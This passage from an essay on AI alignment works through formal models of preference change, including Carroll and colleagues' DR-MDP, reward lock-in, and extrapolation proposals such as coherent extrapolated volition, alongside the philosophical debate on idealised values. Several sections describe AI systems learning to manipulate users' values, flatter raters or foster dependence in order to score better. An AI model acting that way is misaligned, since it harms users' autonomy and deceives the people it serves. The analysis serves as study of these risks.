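The woman choosing among the four plans has the same two readings whichever plan the system picks. But a chatbot or recommender that someone uses for months may change what they want, and they would then judge the result partly by values the system helped shape.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. To follow her first instruction, the assistant has to refuse the second. Suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's eventual satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling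 content, and she approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she gave the first instruction.

### A model in which values can change

The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person might be in. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) consists of:

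- states of the outside world, written s
- cognitive states of the person, written θ, which include anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- actions, written a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next s and the next θ, given the current s, θ and a
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

The transition rule represents influence by letting an action change θ as well as s. Each reward function also evaluates steps that occur while the person is in another state of mind, much as someone sober can have a view about what a barman should do when that person is drunk.

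A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected value of

R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_(H−1), a_(H−1), s_H)

where H, the horizon, is the number of steps. The same θ scores every step, even if the person's state of mind changes along the way. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ, meaning every state of mind that some policy could bring about. If one policy is best by all the reachable reward functions, it has zero regret whichever of them we use. In a normatively ambiguous case, every policy has some regret under at least one of them.

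### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or changes him back. By his original values, each step of doing nothing is worth 10 and each step of showing him the theories is worth −100. By his altered values, doing nothing is worth −100 and showing him the theories is worth 100.

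Suppose the system influences Bob at every step for ten steps. If we score each step by the values he holds when the system acts, the first step counts as −100, because he still has his old values, and the other nine count as 100 each.

| Values used for scoring | Ten steps of influence | Ten steps of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original values throughout | −1,000 | 100 |
| Altered values throughout | 1,000 | −1,000 |
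| Values held at each moment | 800 | 100 |

The regret of constant influence is therefore 1,100 by his original values and zero by either of the other standards. We know everything the system did and what Bob thinks of it in both states of mind, so the disagreement doesn't come from missing data.

The total of 800 also depends on measuring the rewards of Bob's two selves in the same unit. If we divide all of the altered Bob's rewards by 100, that self still ranks every policy as before, but constant influence now scores −100 + 9 = −91 by the values held at each moment, and doing nothing becomes the better policy. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can make such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves.

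They also consider the reply that Bob's original self should have reported a stronger objection. If he scored influence at −1,000, constant influence would total −100 and the system would not influence him. But the altered Bob could then score influence at 200 instead of 100, bringing the total back to 800, and neither self ever has a reason to stop making his scores more extreme.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a developer can't avoid the problem by using a single reward function that takes Bob's state of mind as an input. Doing so, they say, either amounts to scoring each step by the values he holds at that moment or leaves the choice of standard open. They prove that once someone has chosen a way to score whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it, if necessary by including the history in the state. Proxy error is then as well defined as in any other case,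 but the choice of scoring method has to come from outside the model.

### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, most of which resemble an existing method, by testing them on Bob and several other invented cases. One case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a man called Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does not pursue it. The system can motivate him to write, but he will hate the life of a poet if he takes it up.

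| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Policy for Bob | Policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
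| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the system | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how his values develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version | Do nothing | Do nothing |

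Under both real-time and final reward, the system can gain by making the person easier to please. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Final reward constrains the system even less, because it ignores the earlier person's objections. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist maximises final reward even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, so training can reward a chatbot for flattering them or hiding information.

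Judging by the starting values can lock them in, although it seems safer. A developer does roughly this by learning a reward model once and then optimising it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his values, the system will keep him one, and convert him again if he drifts back to his old views by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining may not help, because the system will have maintained Bob's views and he will ask for the same thing when the developer consults him again.

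Derek's case shows that a system that follows a person's starting values can also end up changing them. The policy that makes Derek a poet scores higher by his original ambitious values, but once he is a poet, he scores his life at −10 per step. Natural shifts reward gives the same result because Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy that no reachable version of the person considers worse than inaction. Among such policies, it selects one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. For Bob, each step of influence scores 110 lower than doing nothing by his original values, so only inaction qualifies. In such cases, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

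Even unanimity may be less reassuring than it sounds. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This is acceptable under ParetoUD, because every version of Charlie ranks drinking two units above drinking one. But by the values he holds at the time, his score falls from −1 to −5 a day, because he is now anxious and still short of his target.

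ParetoUD is close to the earlier idea of a determinate error, except that the system's own abilities partly determine which reward functions are on the list. A more persuasive system can produce more versions of Bob, and each new version can veto policies that all the others preferred to inaction. Greater power to influence people therefore tends to leave fewer unanimous improvements.

### How far ahead the system plans

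Another possible remedy is to shorten the horizon. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns a total real-time reward of 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the system influences him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change.

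A short horizon can also create bad incentives. Misleading headlines raise a user's immediate reward but leave her disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will use them, while one with a longer horizon may not, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile to encourage addictive habits, so no single horizon rules out every kind of influence.

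These toy cases show that each notion can fail, but not how often. There is some evidence that real platforms change their users. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the information they saw shifted the emotions they expressed. It also cites a randomised study before the 2018 US election, in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither result shows that a system learned to change people to score better, but both make the model's transition rule realistic.

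### The same numbers with a different story

Most readers will feel that Bob's original values should count and his altered ones should not. Carroll and colleagues test this intuition by changing the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her on the couch. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she is energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired and won't want it.

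The states, actions, transitions and rewards are identical to those in Bob's case. Yet many people would side with the energetic Diana, or at least hesitate. Carroll and colleagues label the influence on Bob undesirable and the nudging of Diana hard to assess, but acknowledge that readers may object to these labels.

Suppose the original Bob and the later, energetic Diana are the right judges. A rule that always favors the starting self then protects Bob but leaves Diana inactive, while one that always favors the later self fails Bob. Any rule that uses only the structure of the model must treat the two cases alike, so it fails in at least one of them. If a correct standard exists, it may therefore be impossible to find from that structure alone.

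One objection is that the model is incomplete because it omits whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to represent everything relevant and to elicit it from people. That is a practical difficulty, so the objection partly stands. The argument shows that these numbers do not determine the right standard, but further facts might, such as whether the system misled Bob.

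### Doubts about a true reward function

Someone who believes in true values can say that one correct reward function underlies both of Bob's states of mind. Carroll and colleagues doubt this because it would require one correct way to weigh a person's different selves, and they think their comparison of the eight notions is evidence against that. The comparison shows that all eight natural candidates give unwelcome results in some cases, but it does not rule out a ninth that avoids them.

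Their second argument is that even if a true reward function exists, nobody could find it. Developers would have to correct people's feedback for every bias, but they can't distinguish biases from preferences by behaviour alone. The alternative is to collect feedback from people in an ideal state of mind, perhaps fully informed, impartial and calm, which nobody can reach. So developers will always work with learned reward functions that appear to change.

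Only the first of these arguments bears on whether the gap is defined. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given state of mind as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her in that state, which makes it a proxy in the sense used earlier. If hunger or a false belief changes her answers, the learned function changes too, even if her values have not. Disagreement between two learned functions is therefore weak evidence that there is no true V behind them. The normative ambiguity is real only if it would remain once such errors were removed.

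Further information would probably settle some conflicts between a person's earlier and later preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish people who are learning what they wanted all along from people whose values really change, through drift, choice or a transforming experience. Someone who tries olives and finds she likes them may have had a definite preference she didn't know about. When values really change, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so further information gives no reason to favour either.

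Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of the optimal policy when preferences change, but they remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends and children whose values are changing, usually in ways others consider acceptable, without any theory of which self should count. Societies also hold elections even though voting theorists have proved that no voting rule has every desirable property. They therefore suggest aiming for acceptable trade-offs. This is a weaker requirement, because a standard of acceptability only has to separate tolerable policies from intolerable ones, not identify the best. Somebody still has to set that standard, and if Bob sets it after the system has changed his values, the original problem returns.

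### Judging how a change came about

Another option is to judge the process that changed Bob rather than choose between Bob before and after the change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had already distinguished permissible preference change from manipulation and stressed that people have preferences about how their preferences change. A DR-MDP has no direct way to express these preferences about change, because its reward functions score actions and states of the world but not changes in a person's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the reward functions to score those changes too.

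*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies the distinction to people whose moral judgements shift while they are giving feedback. If someone is still working out her view as she answers, her later answers reflect a better-formed preference, and developers should give them more weight. If her answers merely fluctuate, developers should use training methods that tolerate noise. A developer therefore has to know why an answer changed before counting the old one as an error.

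*Constructive Alignment*, a direct response to Carroll and colleagues, holds that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, and criticises ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often. It would let a system pursue an estimate of a person's well-being within five limits on how it changes her:

- Inner coherence: it should not set her short-term wants against her longer-term commitments and values.
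- Reflective endorsement: at the end, she should not regret what happened.
- Bounded influence: it should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Bob and Diana are a useful test of these limits. Reflective endorsement does not protect Bob, because the paper measures regret from the person's final state of mind and the altered Bob has none. Bounded influence adds up, over time, the distance between the person's expected preferences and those she would have had under some baseline policy:

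d(θ₀ with the system, θ₀ at baseline) + … + d(θ_T with the system, θ_T at baseline) ≤ B

If Bob's two states of mind are a distance of 1 apart and the baseline is inaction, a budget of B = 3 allows him three steps as a conspiracy theorist. It also allows Diana three energetic steps, because the formula treats her case the same as his. A separate cap on the change at any one step would treat them alike too.

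Epistemic integrity can separate Bob's case from Diana's because it uses information that the original model leaves out. Conspiracy theories would normally give Bob false beliefs, and exercise gives Diana none. But this limit covers only factual errors. It would allow a companion chatbot to make a lonely user dependent on it without misleading her, so one of the other limits would have to rule that out.

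The proposal still assumes a true target, the person's "true experienced well-being", which it treats as definite but unobservable. The five limits therefore restrict how a system may pursue that target but do not specify what determines it. *Constructive Alignment* also concedes that the limits are not uniquely correct, and that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. The choice of baseline is one such decision. Inaction is a sensible baseline for Bob but a poor one for an addict, whose preferences may need to change a great deal.

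In *The Specification Trap* (2026, first released in 2025), Spizzirri argues against fixing the standard at all, because a widely used system changes what the words in its standard mean. Developers might train an assistant to act only with the user's consent, meaning her explicit approval. Users then come to trust the assistant, partly because trusting users are easier to assist, and approve things they would otherwise have refused. Previously, explicit approval accompanied free choice closely enough that nobody had to decide which one consent required. The standard does not specify which one counts, so it is unclear whether the assistant has made an error, even if the developers' records are perfect.

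Spizzirri argues that developers cannot settle conflicts between values by consulting people's preferences about how to resolve them. Those preferences are themselves values and can conflict in the same way, and any rule for choosing among them would be another disputed value. He also thinks frequent retraining is not enough, since the system still optimises a fixed target between updates. He wants an "open specification", in which the system's values, and the concepts that express them, develop through continuing contact with people's moral discussion.

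Lock-in is a serious difficulty for this idea. A standard that keeps updating in response to Bob will change to fit his conspiracy theories, and consulting the wider society helps less if the same system is influencing millions of people. Spizzirri says an open specification must resist manipulation, and admits that its development could be manipulated. He argues that people could monitor that development, as they do a child's moral development, and intervene when it goes wrong. But they would need a standard for recognising when it had, and he leaves open whether their oversight could avoid becoming another fixed specification.

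## Using an extrapolation procedure as the target

Extrapolation might avoid both locking in Bob's original values and giving the system an incentive to change them. Developers would record what Bob is like before the system acts on him, then specify a procedure for working out what he would want if he knew more and had longer to think. The system can't change the answer by later influencing the real Bob, but the answer can still differ from what he wanted at the start.

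The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing the values out.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, so in a sense he already wants box B.

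Write s for the recorded state of a person or group and E for the procedure. Suppose E(s) is a utility function, V_E. Proxy error is then regret against that function:

regret against E = V_E(best available option) − V_E(option the proxy selects)

If the diamond is worth 1 and an empty box is worth 0, a system that gives Fred box A has a regret of 1, even though it obeyed him.

Philosophers worked on such procedures long before anyone applied them to AI, often to explain what is good for a person. Richard Brandt (1979) asked what someone would want after repeatedly and vividly confronting the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. Philosophers call views like Railton's ideal-advisor theories. They use the informed person's advice rather than her own wants because the two can differ. For example, she has no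 use for a dictionary but would advise her uninformed self to buy one. David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible. Michael Smith (1994) asked what a fully rational version of the person would want her to do in her actual circumstances.

### What a procedure has to specify

To turn "what she would want if she knew more" into a procedure, a developer has to decide whose state to use as input, which improvements to apply and in what order, when to stop, and how to combine several people's answers. Yudkowsky's proposal, Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), and Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda for synthesising a person's preferences make these decisions differently.

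| | Coherent extrapolated volition | Christiano's formalisation | Armstrong's synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose state goes in | Everyone alive | One person | One person at a time |
| Improvements | More knowledge, faster thought, personal growth, time spent with others | Time and computing power | Reconciling preferences she already has |
| Order | First which desires count, then what they favour | The simulated person decides | First identify preferences, then combine them |
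| When it stops | When the result no longer calls for a new procedure | When the simulated person hands over a utility function | When it has produced one utility function |
| Several people | Agreement, weighted by strength | The simulated person decides | Weight by intensity and add |

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, became more like the people they wish they were, and spent longer growing up together. Finding the diamond is a case of knowing more. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see an easier way after another week's thought.

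The third improvement changes people more deeply. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he is acting from hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the murder as something Fred wants in the extrapolated sense.

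The procedure first determines whether Fred wants his hatred to count, and only then works out what the desires that count would favour. This order matters because letting the hatred influence the first decision might make it more likely to be counted.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B. He might need years of education to accept other conclusions, and he might never understand what his most distant selves want. The further the extrapolation goes, the less Yudkowsky trusts it as a basis for recommending actions, though he would still use it to warn against them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now but probably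 a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

The "coherent" part of the name refers to combining people's wishes. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. A wish is muddled when it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Yudkowsky calls his measures of muddle and distance ad hoc and expects to replace them. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the combining step as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone's principles and judgements no longer conflict. The AI would then replace its own code with the new code that had the most coherent support.

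He considers extrapolating each person separately but rejects this as a starting point, because separate individuals could not revise the rules that divide them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could still lead to treating people individually later, or to including chimpanzees.

He calls all of this an initial dynamic, and its result might be a better extrapolation procedure, a constitution, or a decision to shut the AI down. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a narrower version in which the procedure generates the AI's utility function. Regret requires the narrower version, because a constitution doesn't assign values to the options.

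### A simulated person who decides

Christiano's procedure leaves most of the decisions to one person. It starts with a mathematical description of that person's brain and places the simulated person in an environment with vast computing power. She can deliberate for as long as she needs before specifying a utility function for the AI to maximise. She could also use the computing power to simulate other people and consult them, so the developers have to choose her but don't have to write a rule for combining everyone's views.

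Christiano says that, as far as he knows, this is the first precise specification of a goal that is "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He doesn't think it adequately solves the problem of controlling AI.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes the design because it assumes less about the nature of morality than a rival proposal does, since the simulated person can work that out for herself. But the commenter worries that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, including the status games they play, and that some people may want to protect their views from further reflection. If the developers picked such a person, she might submit her present opinions on the first day.

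### Synthesising the preferences a person already has

Armstrong extrapolates much less. He starts with partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make when they imagine a situation, such as thinking it would be worse to miss a train than to wait on the platform. According to the Future of Life Institute, which discussed his agenda on its podcast, an AI would do most of the inference of these preferences, but people would have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis. The synthesis also has to include people's preferences about their preferences.

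Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences, and aims to capture them all in a single utility function. Working through the example made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in his agenda.

The choice of method can determine the answer. Take the woman who wants both a quiet life and an interesting one, and suppose the synthesis is a weighted average of her two readings, with a weight w on quiet. The four plans are then worth:

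- A: 20 + 80w
- B: 70
- C: 100 − 60w
- D: 0

C is best if w is below 0.5, B is best between 0.5 and 0.625, and A is best above that. The synthesis gives a single ranking for any w, but we have already supposed that nothing about her favours either reading, so if the method sets w at 0.6, plan B is the right answer only because of the method.

Armstrong's *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers combining several people's utility functions by weighting each by its intensity and adding them. One difficulty he sees is that many preferences are about how other people live. Suppose three neighbours each want a fourth to adopt their religion, with an intensity of 0.4, and she wants to keep her own with an intensity of 1. Adding gives 1.2 to 1 in favour of converting her. A developer who thinks her religion is her own business has to exclude the neighbours' preferences before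 adding, which is another choice about E.

### How a procedure makes the gap definite

A fully specified procedure can give proxy error a definite second term even if nobody ever learns the procedure's output, just as the definition of pi determines pi's 10^100th decimal digit. If s and E are exact and E returns a single utility function, then V_E is definite, and so is a system's regret against it.

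Inconsistent preferences no longer prevent proxy error from being well-defined. Someone's preferences may be circular, but an accurate record of them contains no contradiction. E takes that record as input and can apply any rule to it, such as asking the person to reconsider after seeing the circle. E can also include a rule for filling in missing preferences. This is a large advantage over comparing the proxy directly with what people currently want.

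An extrapolation procedure provides a well-defined target only if it is fully specified. Yudkowsky calls his description of coherent extrapolated volition poetic, and says that an initial dynamic must be well-defined in an engineering sense before anyone can use it to ask what humanity wants. Phrases such as "more the people we wished we were" describe what programmers should look for but do not yet determine an output. His procedure may also return no output, since he wants the AI to stop and call a programmer if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate.

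### Missing the output and choosing the wrong procedure

Developers who choose E and train a system to approximate its output can go wrong in two ways. The system may fail to do what V_E recommends, or E may be the wrong procedure to use.

To separate the two, suppose for now that the woman has true values, W, which E was supposed to find. Let a be the plan the system selects, e the best plan according to V_E, and w* the best plan according to W. Then

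W(w*) − W(a) = [W(w*) − W(e)] + [W(e) − W(a)]

The first bracket is the loss from following E instead of W. The second is the further loss from following the proxy instead of E.

Suppose E returns the lively reading, on which A, B, C and D are worth 20, 70, 100 and 0, but her true values are the quiet reading, on which they are worth 100, 70, 40 and 0. If the system selects B, its regret against E is 100 − 70 = 30. Measured by W, the two parts are:

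- wrong procedure: W(A) − W(C) = 100 − 40 = 60
- missed output: W(C) − W(B) = 40 − 70 = −30

The total loss is 30. The second part is negative because the system's failure to follow E made her better off. If engineers improved the system until it matched E, it would select C. Its regret against E would fall from 30 to 0, but her real loss would rise from 30 to 60. A more intelligent AI could therefore do more harm by calculating the output of a badly chosen procedure more accurately.

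Only the regret of 30 against E can be calculated without W. If there is no W, neither bracket has a value, and "choosing the wrong procedure" needs some other meaning.

### Extrapolation as the source of values or as evidence of them

One possible view is that E's output constitutes the person's values, so that valuing something is just wanting it after the stated improvements. Fred can still be mistaken about his values today, because his present wishes may differ from his improved ones. *On the limits of idealized values* counts this as a main attraction of such views, since they let someone question what she should value and get the answer wrong. But on this view W and V_E are the same function, so the first bracket is always zero and choosing E cannot be a mistake about the person's values.

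Someone who holds this view can reply that only one procedure, E*, constitutes values, and that developers who choose another have made a mistake. Their error is then their regret measured against E*. But someone who makes this reply must explain why E*, rather than some other procedure, constitutes values. She cannot say that E* gives the right answers, because that would assume a standard independent of the procedure.

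Yudkowsky gives an example that shows why some explanation is necessary. A programmer could label a program "volition-extrapolating" even if it models Fred as replaced by a potted plant and decodes the movements of its leaves. The program might return a definite utility function, but Yudkowsky says that Fred and nearly everyone else would object. Yet Fred's objection is one of his present attitudes, which the procedure was supposed to improve on. If we use his present attitudes to judge which procedure is acceptable, they may conflict or leave gaps, as his other preferences do. For example, he might approve of every step in a procedure and still reject its result.

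The alternative is to treat E's output as evidence of values W that exist apart from it, as a doctor treats a test result as evidence of a disease. E can then be the wrong choice in a clear sense, because its output can be misleading evidence about W. But this requires W to exist, and the doubts about whether V is definite also apply to W. Extrapolation might still help people find W, if W exists, but it would not be what makes the gap well-defined.

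Yudkowsky writes in ways that suggest both views. He says that all he can do is take the answer he would give after the improvements and "call it the right answer". Elsewhere, he worries that the procedure might not return what people intuitively want, and considers appointing a Last Judge to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. If the judge rejects it, either E is faulty or she is mistaken. Yudkowsky imagines showing Americans in 1800 what their country would be like in 2000. Many would have been horrified, including most abolitionists, who would have recoiled from interracial marriage. We think they would have been wrong to reject that future, but we are judging by our own values.

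Yudkowsky's main protection against a poor choice of procedure is to let the procedure rewrite itself. Programmers then need only a satisfactory starting point, since the people it extrapolates can ask for a better one. This would correct many errors that people would recognise after reflection, but it doesn't settle what counts as satisfactory, because a bad procedure can return a result in favour of keeping it. For example, a programmer could decode a plant's leaves as a vote for more leaf-reading. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers' choice could greatly affect humanity's future, and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

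### Enoch's argument

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raises this problem for philosophers who think that people's responses, such as their desires, make things valuable. Most of them appeal to idealised desires instead of actual ones, and Enoch asks what reason they have to do so.

Enoch compares idealising with maintaining a watch. We replace the batteries and clean the mechanism because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the reading on his watch determined the time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery, and this reason for maintaining it would disappear. Similarly, better information and calmer reflection make obvious sense if they help people detect existing values. If people's responses create the values, he argues, we need another reason to improve the responses first.

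One possible reason to idealise is that idealised desires give more plausible answers than actual ones. If actual desires determine what is good for someone, then drinking from a bottle of petrol is good for a man who wants gin and thinks the bottle contains it. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealisation gets all such cases right. He replies that this is not enough to justify it, because many theories could be adjusted to match our verdicts. He also thinks the adjustment is ad hoc. The philosophers who make it wanted what is good for someone to suit her as she is, and turned to an improved version of her only when her actual desires gave bad answers.

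Another candidate comes from Lewis, who noticed that people who are unsure whether something is worth wanting try to imagine it more fully. If we already treat informed desires as more authoritative, a theory of value could follow our practice. Enoch answers that the practice counts against such a theory, because people seem to assume, rightly or wrongly, that values are independent of them and that imagining an option gives them a better view of its value.

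Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't defeat a revisionary theory, in which a philosopher claims that ordinary thinking about value is confused and proposes a replacement that preserves its useful parts. This concession is substantial, since several of the philosophers he discusses, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, presented their theories in roughly this spirit.

### Replies to Enoch

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends a reason to idealise that doesn't assume independent values. He argues that idealising gives people an accurate idea of what each option would be like. Someone may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing how incompatible they are. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get.

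Sobel compares this with a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case traces of toothpaste spoil the first taste. They don't need to know which flavour should win, and could run the test blind. The precautions are meant to make her preference respond to the facts about what each flavour tastes like. They can serve this purpose even if there is no prior fact about which flavour is best for her.

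He also rejects Enoch's claim that theories of this kind should start with actual desires. If someone has never wanted butter pecan ice cream but would love it if she tried it, the ice cream is already connected to her tastes. Similarly, visitors to a town ask the locals about restaurants and don't regard the desires they will form after hearing the answer as alien to them.

A critic could say that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, so her actual desires alone set the goal and the test merely tells her how to reach it. Sobel considers this reading, which resembles a view of the philosopher Donald Hubin, and replies that Enoch cannot rely on it, because Enoch demands a further reason even for counting only the things people want for their own sake. This reply is effective against Enoch but does not refute Hubin's view. A developer who adopted Hubin's view would use E to find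 the best means to people's present ends, and any gaps in those ends would remain.

If Sobel is right, choosing E can be a mistake in at least one way, because a procedure is defective if it gives people a false picture of their options, whatever it returns. For example, a developer might show the woman the parties and travel of an interesting life but leave out the loneliness. We could call that an error without knowing which plan she ought to prefer, because we would be comparing the picture with what the lives are actually like. But Sobel has doubted that anyone could have an accurate picture of every option at once, since someone who has experienced many kisses can no longer experience one as a first kiss.

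His reason supports only some of the improvements in the proposals for AI. It clearly supports telling Fred where the diamond is, but not removing Fred's hatred, because Fred might know exactly what Steve's death would be like and want it anyway. It also doesn't determine how much weight Armstrong's synthesis should give to quiet. Two procedures can describe the plans accurately and still differ in these ways, so their accuracy gives no ground for calling either mistaken. Sobel also limits his defence here to theories of a person's own well-being, though he thinks it extends to reasons for action. Values can include more than well-being, as when someone knowingly sacrifices her interests for her children.

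Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the dispute has continued. In *Normative Reasons*, Jurjako offers two replies to Enoch. One is to take the revisionary route that Enoch left open. The other is to compare reasons with colours and argue that our talk about reasons presupposes only that we can misrepresent them, not that they are independent of us. A white wall looks red under a red lamp, and we can call that appearance misleading even if being white is just a matter of looking white to normal observers in daylight. The analogy shows that our responses can create a property and still sometimes misrepresent it. It helps less in choosing E, because people agree far more about what counts as normal light than about what counts as normal reflection.

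Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, ties a person's reasons to what would move her to act if she were rational. He deliberately leaves "rational" somewhat open, so that people can refine and negotiate it in light of their experience, and he does not assume that all rational people would agree. A theory of what reasons are can leave the term open, but a developer who does so has no definite V_E and therefore no definite regret.

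Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation overlook the different roles it can play, and that subjectivism does require it, though not in the form most subjectivists think. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) defends a version of subjectivism without ideal conditions. It addresses the worry that oppressed people may come to want less because they can get less, and argues that it is a mistake to replace their adapted preferences with idealised ones. If that is right, the target is again what people actually favour, and inconsistent preferences are again an obstacle to defining the error.

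The revisionary route suits developers better than it suits many philosophers, because developers need a workable target whether or not it captures what everyone already means by "values". They could choose E the way a legislature chooses a voting age. No fact makes 18 the true voting age, but 3 and 60 would be bad choices given what the rule is for. Calling E wrong would then mean that it serves its purpose badly. Regret against E would be as exact as E's specification. The error in choosing E would be less definite if its purpose were vague, and people who disagree about what they want from an AI may also disagree about that purpose.

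## When extrapolations give different answers

Suppose developers define the target as what a person would want after hearing every relevant argument. This rule doesn't specify the order of the arguments or the point at which she stops thinking. If either detail changes her conclusion, the rule describes several targets, and a system can have a different regret against each.

### Two arguments

The woman who wants both a quiet life and an interesting one puts weight w on quiet. With the blended values calculated earlier, plan C is best if w is below 0.5, B is best from 0.5 to 0.625, and A is best above that. Her w starts at 0.5. Hearing argument X, a good case for quiet, moves w halfway to 1. Hearing argument Y, an equally good case for an interesting life, halves w.

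| Order | Weight on quiet | Best plan | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375 | C | 0 |
| Y, then X | 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625 | A and B tie | 7.5 |

She hears the same two arguments in either case and believes nothing false. But the proxy selects plan C, which is right if she hears the arguments in one order and wrong if she hears them in the other.

Hearing the arguments again does not settle her view. X moves her weight halfway to 1 and Y halves it, so if they alternate forever, her weight approaches two thirds after each X and one third after each Y. Plan A is then best if she stops after X, and plan C is best if she stops after Y. A procedure that returns "the view she finally settles on" therefore returns nothing, and regret against it is undefined. A procedure that returns her view after 1,000 arguments gives an answer, but stopping after 1,001 would change which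 plan is best.

Her original values also stop affecting the result. Each round of two arguments removes three quarters of the distance between her weight and its long-run value, so her weight ends up alternating between one third and two thirds whether it started at 0.9 or 0.1. We could average the two to get 0.5, but that is another decision about the procedure, and it leaves B and C tied.

Other procedures settle down, but in more than one place. Suppose she listens only to arguments for whichever value she already favours. If her weight on X starts at 0.51, she keeps hearing arguments for X and the weight climbs towards 1, whereas if it starts at 0.49, it falls towards 0. Both end points are stable, and a trivial difference at the start determines which one she reaches.

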